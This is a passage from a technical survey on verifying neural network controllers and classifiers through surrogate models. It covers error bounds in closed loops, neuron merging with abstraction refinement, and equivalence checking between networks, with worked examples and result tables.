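In a closed loop, a disagreement at one step changes the states that follow. Start both controllers in the same state, with the same disturbances, and let δₜ be the probability that f and g disagree in the state that the surrogate's run reaches at step t. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so that disagreement must occur in a state on the surrogate's run. The probability that the runs diverge within T steps is therefore at most

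δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

If every term is 1%, the bound is 50% after 50 steps and useless after 100.

The probabilities refer to states that the surrogate visits, so a test on uniformly drawn distances doesn't supply them. For example, if the tree always stops the car at 12 m, the car never reaches the gap, every δₜ is zero, and the network drives exactly as the tree does. A proof that the car never hits the obstacle under the tree's control would then also hold for the network, at least from those starting states, even though the network still violates the engineer's rule about braking below 15 m.

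### How a small error grows in a closed loop

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the two controllers will rarely choose exactly the same action. The runs then separate from the first step, and the proof has to limit how far apart they get. Let F(s, u) be the state that follows when the controller takes action u in state s. Let sₜ be the network's state at step t, zₜ the surrogate's, and e(t) the distance between them. Both runs start in the same state, so e(0) = 0. The derivation uses three constants:

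- Lₛ limits how far apart two next states can be, per unit of difference between the current states.
- Lᵤ limits the same distance per unit of difference between the actions.
- K limits the surrogate's slope, meaning how much its action changes per unit of change in the state.

The actions differ for two reasons: the models are different functions, and they are now looking at different states. This gives

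|f(sₜ) − g(zₜ)| ≤ |f(sₜ) − g(sₜ)| + |g(sₜ) − g(zₜ)| ≤ ε + K·e(t).

Putting this into the system's dynamics gives the error at the next step:

e(t+1) ≤ Lₛ·e(t) + Lᵤ·(ε + K·e(t)) = a·e(t) + Lᵤ·ε, where a = Lₛ + Lᵤ·K.

After n steps, for any a other than 1, the total is at most

e(n) ≤ Lᵤ·ε·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

If a is below 1, the error never exceeds Lᵤ·ε/(1 − a), however long the run lasts. If a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. With a = 1.1, Lᵤ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.016 after 10 steps, 1.16 after 50 and 138 after 100. If the surrogate stays at least 0.5 units away from danger, the bound is small enough to guarantee the network's safety for 10 steps, but not for 50.

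The derivation uses ε at the states the network visits, but the verifier has computed only the states the surrogate visits. The verifier therefore uses induction. At each step, it widens the surrogate's set of states by e(t) and checks that the widened set lies inside X. If it does, the network's state is also in X, and ε applies to the next step.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses a bound of this type with a network as the surrogate for a conventional safety controller. It assumes that the approximation error on any bounded region is at most some constant, because networks can approximate such functions well. This property guarantees that such a constant exists, but a proof about a particular system also requires its value.

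*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that exponential growth can be a real effect, though it is sometimes an artefact of crude constants. In some systems where both the dynamics and the expert are smooth and stable, a broad class of imitators must do exponentially worse over the length of the run than their error on the expert's states would suggest. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The result concerns error on the states the expert visits, which is a weaker measure than the uniform bound ε. An imitator may behave arbitrarily badly once it leaves those states, whereas ε also limits its error there, as long as it stays in X.

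### Treating the difference as a disturbance

A different proof doesn't need the slope K or the exponential formula. Since f and g differ by at most ε, the network's action in any state equals the surrogate's action plus a disturbance of size at most ε. Every run of the network's closed loop is therefore also a possible run of the surrogate's loop with such disturbances. If the verifier proves that the surrogate's loop stays safe under every sequence of disturbances of size up to ε, the network's loop is safe too.

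A one-dimensional system shows how much this can gain. Let the next state be s + 0.1u, and let the surrogate steer back towards zero with u = −s. Here Lₛ = 1, Lᵤ = 0.1 and K = 1, so a = 1.1, as in the calculation above, and with ε = 0.01 the runs could be 1.16 apart after 50 steps. But the disturbed loop is

s′ = s + 0.1(−s + d) = 0.9s + 0.1d.

Each step shrinks an existing deviation by a tenth and adds at most 0.001, so the deviation never exceeds 0.01. The general formula treats every reaction of the controller as if it increased the deviation. A verifier that analyses the loop directly can account for the controller's corrections.

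This also works for trees. The exponential formula doesn't apply to them because a tree's output jumps at each threshold, so no finite K limits its slope. Instead, the verifier replaces the action u at each leaf with the range from u − ε to u + ε. The jumps limit how small ε can be. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the tree's error on at least one side of a threshold must be at least half the size of the jump there. For example, if a tree switches from no braking to full braking at 20 m and the network's brake command is continuous, ε must be at least half of full braking.

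In the original braking example, with its on-off brake, ε is 1. The allowed disturbances then include one that cancels the brake at every step, so no verifier could prove that a moving car stops in time.

Control engineers use the same argument to carry a proof from a conventional controller to a network. Model predictive control chooses each action by optimising over predicted future states, which can be slow, so engineers may want a network that imitates it. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) states as a corollary that if the original controller tolerates input disturbances up to ε, and the network stays within ε of it, then the system under the network's control is stable and always remains in the region where the original controller works. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also fixes the error bound in advance, designs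 the controller to withstand it, and then selects data and trains the network to meet it. Choosing ε first is better than measuring it afterwards and hoping that the margin is large enough, but only someone who designs both models can do it.

When the network is trained first, the surrogate has to be fitted to it. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates a network controller with polynomials, estimates a bound on the error, and uses both to compute a set containing every state the system can reach under the network's control. *Cocktail* (2021) also uses a polynomial surrogate, and adds its error to the disturbances the system already faces. The same approach works when the surrogate replaces the system instead of the controller. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) trains a network to imitate a system's dynamics, certifies a bound on its error, and adds that error as a disturbance.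 If the resulting model can't reach an unsafe state, neither can the original system.

The disturbance approach can be too pessimistic because it lets d take its worst value at every step, whereas the real difference between f and g in a given state is fixed. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with bounding the distance between runs. Their original networks controlled three simulated systems from camera images, and the surrogates were small networks that received the true state instead. For each network and its surrogate, they widened either the surrogate's reachable states by the distance between runs or its actions by the difference between actions. They took both limits from simulated runs, so the guarantees hold only with 95% probability.

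The table shows the share of truly safe starting regions that each approach verified, using several surrogates per system.

| System | Widening the states | Widening the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 74.5% | 72.4% |

This looks like the opposite of the one-dimensional example, where the disturbance argument was far better, because Geng and colleagues measured the distance between runs directly instead of deriving it from worst-case constants. Measured distances reflect how the controllers correct their errors. However, proving such a distance for every starting state would require analysing the network's own closed loop, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. For a proof without statistical assumptions, the disturbance approach is usually more practical.

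### Which properties transfer

If the surrogate's outputs are always within ε of the network's, a proven limit on the surrogate's outputs also holds for the network when it has a margin of at least ε. A proven classification also holds when the top class leads by more than 2ε. A proof that a closed-loop system stays out of an unsafe region carries over if its margin covers the accumulated error or if the proof allows for disturbances.

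Properties that compare the outputs on two inputs are harder to transfer because the error can enter at both. Suppose the surrogate's slope is at most K. For any inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |g(x) − g(y)| + 2ε ≤ K·|x − y| + 2ε.

This bound is informative for inputs that are far apart but nearly useless for close ones. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and inputs 0.001 apart, the surrogate's outputs differ by at most 0.001, but the network's could differ by 0.021, so the network may still contain steep steps as long as they are small.

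Monotonicity, the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output, does not transfer from the surrogate to the network for any positive ε. For example, g(x) = x always increases, and f(x) = x + ε·sin(2x/ε) never differs from it by more than ε, but the slope of f is 1 + 2cos(2x/ε), which repeatedly falls to −1. The proof about g guarantees only that f never drops by more than 2ε as its input increases. The braking tree has a similar property, because if it brakes at one distance, it also brakes at every shorter distance. The network lacks this property, because it brakes at 10.5 m but not at 9.5 m.

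Stability transfers to the network in a weaker form. In the one-dimensional system above, the surrogate brings the state to rest at exactly zero, but the proof for the network only shows that the state ends up within 0.01 of zero, where it may keep moving. That is good enough for most controllers. Proving that the network also brings the state to rest at zero would require the surrogate's error to be zero at that point.

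### Testing the surrogate's counterexamples

A counterexample for the surrogate is useful even when no proof relates the two models, because anyone can run the network on it. If the network also violates the property there, the fault is real. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious and shows only that the surrogate is inaccurate or has too little margin. Bastani and colleagues found a spurious counterexample in Pong, where the extracted tree lost a game that the network won.

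With a uniform error bound ε, g(x) > c + ε implies f(x) > c, so a violation larger than ε needs no test on the network. But running the network once takes little compute and also settles smaller violations. The algorithm of Elboher and colleagues tests each counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is real, the algorithm reports it. Otherwise, it makes the surrogate more precise and tries again. Xiang and Shao instead sent all nine of their unsettled networks to full verification. Running the original networks on the surrogates' counterexamples might have exposed the three unsafe ones much sooner.

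### A residual network and its continuous counterpart

*Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) applies a formal error bound to two kinds of model. A residual network with a single block adds a correction to its input u, so its output is u + r(u), where r is a small network. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) treats r as a velocity. Its state x starts at u and moves at the rate r(x) for one unit of time, and its final value is the output. The residual network approximates this motion with a single step at the initial velocity r(u), so either model can serve as a surrogate for the other.

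The error is what the straight step misses. Expanding the neural ODE's path to second order gives

neural ODE output = u + r(u) + ½·r′(x*)·r(x*),

where r′ is the matrix of derivatives of r, and x* is some unknown state along the path. For a state with several components, this form is not quite right, because x* can differ from one component to the next. The bound survives in the experiment because Sayed and colleagues enclose all the possible errors in a box, which limits each component separately.

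Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the neural ODE can pass through, from any input in X.
2. Enclose the values of ½·r′(x)·r(x) over that whole set. This is the error set.
3. Compute a set that contains every output of the model chosen as the surrogate.
4. Add the error set to it, or subtract each error when the neural ODE is the surrogate, and check that the result lies within the safe outputs.

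If the last check fails, the answer is "unknown". The error set describes the error in more detail than ε does, since it can be narrow in one direction and wide in another, or lie mostly on one side of zero.

They tested the method on a five-dimensional system with a safety property about two of its components, and proved the property in both directions. The largest error in any component was 0.064. An older bound, adapted from Sander, Ablin and Peyré's *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, gave 0.64 and an error box about 16 million times larger in volume, and the proof failed with it. Some outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the set computed for the residual network, so checking that set without adding the error box would not have covered the neural ODE.

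It is less clear how much work this saves. Whichever model is the surrogate, the first step analyses the neural ODE and produces a set that contains its outputs. To verify the neural ODE, one could check that set against the property directly. Using the residual network as a surrogate helps only if the set is accurate enough to bound the error but too rough to prove the property. When the neural ODE is the surrogate instead, the residual network in the test is a single short calculation, which a verifier can handle without a surrogate.

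The result also covers only one residual block with smooth activations, though Sayed and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU. In *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayed (2026) plans to extend the approach to recurrent and convolutional networks, and also to verify the full control loop of an underwater vehicle. Deeper residual networks may be harder to pair with a neural ODE. Sander and colleagues showed that the distance between the two models need not shrink to zero as layers are added, unless the corrections change smoothly from one layer to the next.

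## Building the surrogate out of the network so that proofs transfer

The proofs described so far bound the difference between two finished models. Another option is to derive the surrogate from the network's own weights, in steps that each preserve a known relation, such as g(x) ≥ f(x) for every input x. A proof that g stays below a limit c then holds for f as well, so there is no need to measure fidelity or compute an error bound. The difficulty is making g compact without making it so inaccurate that the verifier can't prove anything useful about it.

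### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink a ReLU network by merging pairs of neurons. They assume that the network has one output and that the property is an upper limit on it. A few extra neurons can put many other properties into this form. For example, the score y₂ exceeds neither y₁ nor y₃ exactly when the sum ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is at most zero.

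A merge is safe only if changing a neuron's value moves the output in a known direction. Ordinarily, one neuron may raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. The method therefore works backwards from the output and splits each such neuron into copies. All copies have the same incoming weights, and so the same value, but each keeps only the outgoing connections that affect the output in one direction. Elboher and colleagues also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, so one neuron can become four. The new network computes the same function, but the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200.

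Every neuron is now either increasing, meaning that the output rises when its value rises, or decreasing. Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and have the same type and the same sign of outgoing weights. For two increasing neurons, the merged neuron has these weights:

- From each neuron in the previous layer, it takes the larger of the two old weights.
- To each neuron in the next layer, it takes the sum of the two old weights.

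Merged decreasing neurons take the smaller of the two incoming weights. Taking the larger weight, as is done for increasing neurons, makes the merged neuron's value at least as high as either original value if its inputs are non-negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, and if the network's own inputs can be, one can shift their range to start at zero.

A small network from Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, shows the effect. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons. For positive x, the neurons return 10x and x, and the output adds them with weights 3 and 4, so

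f(x) = 3·10x + 4·x = 34x.

Both neurons are increasing. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of 10, the larger of 10 and 1, and an outgoing weight of 3 + 4 = 7, so

g(x) = 7·10x = 70x.

When x lies between 20 and 21, f lies between 680 and 714 and g between 1,400 and 1,470. A verifier could use g to prove that f never exceeds 1,500, but not that f never exceeds 800, although f easily satisfies that limit too.

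### Splitting neurons again

When a merge has made the surrogate too inaccurate, the method undoes it. The whole procedure is a version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique for verifying software and hardware:

1. Merge neurons to produce a surrogate g.
2. Ask a verifier whether g stays below the limit. If it does, so does f, and the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise, run f on the counterexample. If f also exceeds the limit, report a real violation.
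4. If the counterexample is spurious, split a merged neuron and return to step 2.

Splitting a neuron can only lower g or leave it unchanged, and g never falls below f. After enough splits, g computes the same function as f, so the procedure ends as long as each verifier run does. In the small example with a limit of 800, the verifier may return x = 20, where g is 1,400 and f is 680. The only possible split restores the original network, so using the surrogate has added a verifier run without saving any work.

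In a larger network, the verifier must choose which neurons to merge and which to split off. Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons that have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). One of their rules merges the pair with the closest weights, which is the first and third because their weights differ by at most 1. Now suppose all three have merged into one neuron with weights (4, −1), and a spurious counterexample sends the values (1, 0) into this layer. The original neurons return 1, 4 and 2, while the merged one returns 4. For each original neuron, the splitting rule multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and keeps the largest product. The results are 9, 0 and 4, so the rule splits off the first neuron. A poor choice slows verification, but it can't make a proof wrong.

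### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They compared two ways to build the initial surrogate. One merges neurons as far as possible, leaving at most four in each hidden layer. The other stops merging once the surrogate violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, though they had expected the more cautious start to be better. They suggest that very small surrogates are so quick to check that a few extra rounds of splitting hardly matter.

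With that start, they checked two properties on every network, with a limit of 20 hours for each of the 90 queries. Marabou alone solved 35 and the merging method solved 58. On queries both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds, almost 18 hours, to 1,045 seconds. However, the surrogates that settled the queries were larger than the original networks, averaging 385 neurons to the originals' 310, counting inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues presume these surrogates were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

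The second test checked whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. The final surrogates averaged only 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15.07 seconds to 0.026. But the merging method solved 805 of the 900 queries in the time allowed, while Marabou alone solved all of those and another 88.

### How much of the network comes back

These results point to the main objection to merging, which is that an inaccurate surrogate produces spurious counterexamples. Each one forces a split, so after several failed attempts the procedure may end up verifying a surrogate as large as the original network. To measure this effect, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) compared the earlier method with their own tool, NARv, in *Abstraction and Refinement*. They ran 900 robustness queries on the ACAS Xu networks at each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per query.

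The table gives the number of queries solved and the average number of hidden neurons in the surrogates that settled them, compared with 300 in the original networks. For the earlier method, it shows results for the cautious start, which solved more queries than full merging in this test.

| Size of input change | Solved, earlier method | Hidden neurons, earlier method | Solved, NARv | Hidden neurons, NARv |
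|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 892 | 860 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 815 | 882 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 497 | 887 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 327 | 884 | 886 | 229 |

Even on the queries it solved, the earlier method ended with almost three times as many hidden neurons as the original network. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 104 hidden neurons that Elboher and colleagues reported for robustness queries with a larger input change of 0.1. One possible reason is that they chose inputs where the network strongly preferred its advice, and checked only whether the second-best advice could overtake it. They also allowed 20 hours per query instead of one.

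Liu and colleagues attribute much of the growth to the first step, which can quadruple the network before any merging starts. They found that separating increasing from decreasing neurons is enough, so their version at most doubles it. They also added a second way to remove neurons, called freezing. It replaces an increasing neuron with the highest value it can take on the inputs in question, or a decreasing neuron with the lowest, and adds that constant's effect to the next layer. In one of their examples, the original network returns 5. Merging two of its neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them at its upper limit of 2 raises it only to 7.

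NARv solved at least about 98% of the queries at every size of change, and it was over 12 times faster on average than either version of the earlier method. But its final surrogates had 70% to 90% as many hidden neurons as the original networks, so the objection is right about size, at least for these compact networks. The method can still be useful, because a modest reduction can save a lot of time when verification time grows exponentially with network size.

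Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with direct verification by Marabou on two larger networks. The first has 512 hidden neurons and recognises handwritten digits. With the smallest input change, Marabou took 60 seconds on average and NARv took 100. With the largest, Marabou solved 7 of 25 problems within ten hours each and NARv solved 20. On the second network, which has 600 hidden neurons and classifies small colour photographs, Marabou solved 16 of 48 problems and NARv solved 34. Merging neurons helps when direct verification is slow, but adds time on problems that a verifier can solve quickly.

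Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid spurious counterexamples by raising the limit that the surrogate must stay below. In their small network, g is never below 1,400 and f is never above 714, so g exceeds f by at least 686. If g stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, then f stays below 800. The highest value of g is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without a split. Their tool finished 2,674 queries across all its test networks, compared with 1,618 for the method without raised limits, but it finished fewer on one of the three digit-recognition networks (529 compared with 595).

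This gain probably comes from computing good bounds on the original network, not from the surrogate. Let u be the computed upper bound on f and l the computed lower bound on g. The raised limit is c + l − u. Since g is never below l, it can meet that limit only if u ≤ c. In that case the bound on f already proves the property, as an upper bound of 714 does for a limit of 800. The experiments fit this explanation. With the crudest method of computing bounds, the tool finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the method without raised limits. With a better way of computing bounds, it finished 851.

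### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

The methods above compare neurons by their weights or by the values they can take. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares the values they take on actual inputs. It runs the network on a set of examples, records each neuron's values, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neurons in the same layer that have similar values. One neuron from each group then replaces the whole group, keeping its own incoming weights and taking over the outgoing weights of the others. A search chooses the number of groups in each layer so that the smaller network's accuracy stays above a set level.

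In a wide network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, clustering removed 61.7% of the neurons and reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by only 0.01%. The verifier DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the smaller one. Ashok and colleagues suggest that the smaller network could replace the original, in which case no proof has to transfer.

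If the original network stays in use, the proof has to allow for errors in both directions, because a representative's value may be higher or lower than those of the neurons it replaces. DeepPoly computes a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value. Ashok and colleagues widen these limits, layer by layer, by the distance ε between each neuron and its representative. In their worked example, the correct class scores at least 5 in the smaller network and the other class at most 4. After widening, the limits are 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof transfers only if ε is below 1/3.

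They tried this on a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. DeepPoly proved the original network robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The table shows the results as clustering removed more of the network.

| Neurons removed | Images proved for the original | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but none of those proofs transferred to the original. Increasing the reduction from 14.7% to 19.4% saved two minutes but lost every transferable proof. Clustering could remove most of a wide network with almost no loss of accuracy, but in these tests proofs transferred only when the reduction was much smaller.

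The transfer proof also has a gap. Ashok and colleagues define ε from the neurons' values on the sampled inputs, but their proof uses it as a limit over the whole region around an image. For example, if two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 3x) and the only sample is x = 0, both return 0 and ε is 0. At x = 0.1 they return 0.1 and 0.3. If the output is their sum, the original network returns 0.4, while the merged network with the first neuron as representative returns 0.2, a difference that an ε of 0 does not cover. Closing the gap requires at least a proven limit on the difference between the neurons over the whole region. Without one, the link between the two networks still rests on measured agreement, here between neurons instead of outputs.

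### Making the merge itself checkable

The CORA toolbox avoids this gap with intervals. It computes bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every input in X, then deletes a group of neurons with similar bounds and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as a range. The 2025 framework of Elboher and colleagues includes an example with three such neurons. Two always return 0, and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so that range is added to the next neuron's bias. The resulting surrogate over-approximates the original network.

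The framework's proof that the merge is sound has one step for each layer. In each step, an independent checker confirms that the remaining weights are copies of the originals and that the new range equals the deleted neurons' limits multiplied by their outgoing weights. If every step is correct, the surrogate's outputs include all of the original network's outputs. The checker doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, so it can be a much simpler program than CORA. It can also use exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors but is slower.

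To prove the property for the surrogate, Elboher and colleagues use Marabou, which can already produce proofs for ordinary networks. They give two ways to encode CORA's ranges for Marabou. One replaces each equation that contains a range with a pair of inequalities, and the other treats the uncertain constant as an extra input that may take any value in the range. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of cases it considers, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so Elboher and colleagues expect proofs to be shorter and faster to produce with smaller surrogates. To save time, their algorithm produces a proof only after ordinary verification of the surrogate succeeds.

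### Converting a controller into an equivalent tree

Inaccuracy is not a problem if the surrogate computes exactly the same function as the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a ReLU network that chooses among a few actions into an equivalent soft decision tree. Chang and colleagues calculate every weight in the tree from the network's weights, whereas Frosst and Hinton trained their soft trees on a network's predictions. Each inner node tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, is positive. The input follows a single path to a leaf, which specifies one action.

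The algorithm keeps track of which inputs can reach each node and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If some hidden neuron is active for some of those inputs and inactive for others, branch on whether it is active, starting with the earliest layer.
2. If every hidden neuron is settled but more than one action can still have the highest score, branch on which of two scores is higher.
3. If one action always wins, make the node a leaf with that action.

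The second rule works because the scores are linear functions of the inputs once we know which neurons are active. The tree stays manageable because the algorithm never creates a branch that no input can reach. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(x − 5). Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive, but here the second can't be active unless the first is. The tree first tests whether x is above 2 and, only if it is, tests whether x is above 5, which leaves three cases.

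Earlier exact conversions produced trees whose size could grow exponentially with the width of the widest hidden layer. Chang and colleagues state that theirs grows only polynomially with that width. A standard result in geometry shows how this is possible and what it depends on. A single layer of m neurons divides a space of d inputs into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of m. For 50 neurons and two inputs, that is 1,276 regions, compared with about 10¹⁵ combinations of active and inactive neurons. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the limit is already 2.4 million for one layer. Each further layer can divide every region again by the same factor, so six layers of 50 allow up to about 10³⁸. Real networks may have far fewer regions than this, but the formula is polynomial in the width only when the number of inputs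 and layers stays fixed. With at least as many inputs as neurons in the first layer, all 2ᵐ combinations can occur, so for a network that reads images the limit is no better than trying every combination.

Chang and colleagues propose verifying the tree while the network continues to make the decisions. They tested the conversion on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, where the controller reads two numbers, position and speed, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network. In CartPole, where the controller reads four numbers, it was up to twice as fast. Two problems are too few to show a trend, but a smaller gain with more inputs is what one would expect from the count of regions.

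## Proving a bound on the difference between two models

The surrogate often exists before anyone thinks of transferring a proof between it and the network. An engineer may have trained it on the network's outputs, or compressed the network to fit a small chip. These processes don't guarantee any relation between the two models, so a verifier has to prove one afterwards by analysing both models together.

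### Two definitions of equivalence

Two models f and g are ε-equivalent on an input set X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X,

where ‖·‖ is usually the largest difference in any single output. This is a uniform error bound under another name. The models are top-1 equivalent on X if they give the highest score to the same class for every x in X.

Neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. A small difference in scores can change the class when the two highest scores are close. If g multiplies all of f's scores by 100, the classes always match, but the outputs may be far apart. Only ε-equivalence makes sense for a controller that outputs a steering angle. Top-1 equivalence is closer to what people care about in a classifier, but it is much harder to prove efficiently.

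### Why separate bounds are too loose

The simplest way to bound the difference is to compute a range for each model's output and subtract, but this can give a bound that is far too wide because it ignores the fact that both models receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x, for inputs between −1 and 1. The outputs lie between −2.1 and 2.1 for f, and between −2 and 2 for g. Subtracting the ranges allows for f at its highest while g is at its lowest, so the result runs from −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the computed range is 41 times as wide as it needs to be.

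Keeping x as a symbol solves this for linear models, since 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x. But if each model ends in a ReLU, neither is linear over the whole range. A simple interval method then uses only the separate output ranges, 0 to 2.1 and 0 to 2, so it bounds the difference between −2 and 2.1.

Paulsen and colleagues also tried to prove with two existing verifiers that a network has the same outputs as an identical copy. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not find a proof however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

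ReluDiff pairs each neuron in f with its counterpart in g and carries a bound on their difference from layer to layer. Suppose a connection has weight w in f and v in g, and the neuron feeding it has value a in f and b in g. Then

w·a − v·b = w·(a − b) + (w − v)·b.

The term w·(a − b) scales the difference accumulated so far, and (w − v)·b adds the effect of the changed weight. Both are small when g is a near-copy of f. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so a difference of at most 0.1 before the ReLU is still at most 0.1 after it, even if the verifier can't determine whether either neuron is active. When the final bound is too large, ReluDiff splits the input region and recomputes the bound on each part. It chooses which input to split by comparing the slopes of the two networks, since an input with a strong effect on both outputs may have little effect on their difference.

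Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on networks whose weights they had truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table leaves out 300 easier problems in which only three pixels of an image could change. ReluDiff solved all of them. In the digit problems shown, every pixel could change by up to 3 units on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Typical scores | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by ReluVal | Total time, ReluDiff |
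|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.05 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 123 of 142 | 69 | 13 hours |
| Digits, small | 300 | 1 | −10 to 10 | 100 of 100 | 47 | 29 seconds |
| Digits, medium | 1,024 | 1 | −10 to 10 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 78 seconds |
| Digits, large | 4,096 | 1 | −10 to 10 | 22 of 100 | 0 | 39 hours |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.25 | −20 to 20 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 29 seconds |

These bounds are useful but not very tight. For ACAS Xu, ε is a twentieth of the range of scores, so the bound guarantees unchanged advice only where the best action leads by more than 0.1. The method can also reach its limit quickly, as it did on the large digit network, even for a change as slight as halving the number of bits in each weight.

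Much of the remaining error comes from ReLUs that may be either active or inactive, where ReluDiff replaces a formula in the inputs with plain numbers. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) instead bounds the difference between two such ReLUs with sloping planes, which keep part of the formula. It also gives some of these differences their own symbols so that errors can cancel in later layers. In a small example that rounds every weight to a whole number, subtracting separate bounds gives a range from −21.83 to 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this to −3.11 to 2.56, the sloping planes narrow it to −1.97 to 1.42, and adding the symbols narrows it to −1.65 to 1.18. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

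### Networks with different architectures

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff require every neuron in one network to have a counterpart in the other. They can handle deleted neurons by setting their weights to zero, but the neurons of a student network with its own layers and widths have no natural pairing with those of the original.

An earlier tool, MILPEquiv, instead uses mixed-integer programming. It encodes both networks and the equivalence property as a single optimisation problem, with integer variables that indicate which ReLUs are active. The encoding doesn't require the networks to have the same shape.

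Another method is geometric path enumeration. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extends it from one network to two. The paper's tool, NNEquiv, sends a set of inputs through f. Whenever a ReLU is active for some of the inputs and inactive for others, NNEquiv splits the set in two, so f is linear on every piece that reaches the output. It then sends each piece through g, splitting further where necessary. On each final piece, both networks are linear functions of the same inputs, so a linear program can find their largest difference there.

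The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Near-copies are difficult because two almost identical ReLUs cut the set in almost the same place, leaving a thin piece between the cuts. Exact splitting took 54,390 seconds over nine test problems. Approximating some ReLUs instead of splitting on them reduced this to 1,553 seconds. The table compares this approximate version with MILPEquiv, using a time limit of three hours per problem. The digit networks take images of only 8 by 8 pixels as input.

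| Pair of networks | Property | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1,1 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1,1 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1,2 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1,2 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
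| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

NNEquiv did better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and MILPEquiv usually did better on inputs of 64 pixels. The retrained copies have the same architecture as the originals, so Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues could also try ReluDiff on them. Truncation had changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average, while retraining had changed them by about 0.48. ReluDiff was much slower than NNEquiv on the retrained copies and timed out for the smaller values of ε. ReluDiff therefore requires the two networks to have close weights as well as the same architecture.

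### Approximate bisimulation

Xiang and Shao, whose ACAS Xu proofs appeared earlier, describe the same kind of bound in the language of control theory. They call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if, for every input in X, their outputs are at most ε apart. (The term has a second meaning: Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, uses it for a way of merging neurons with nearly equal incoming weights.)

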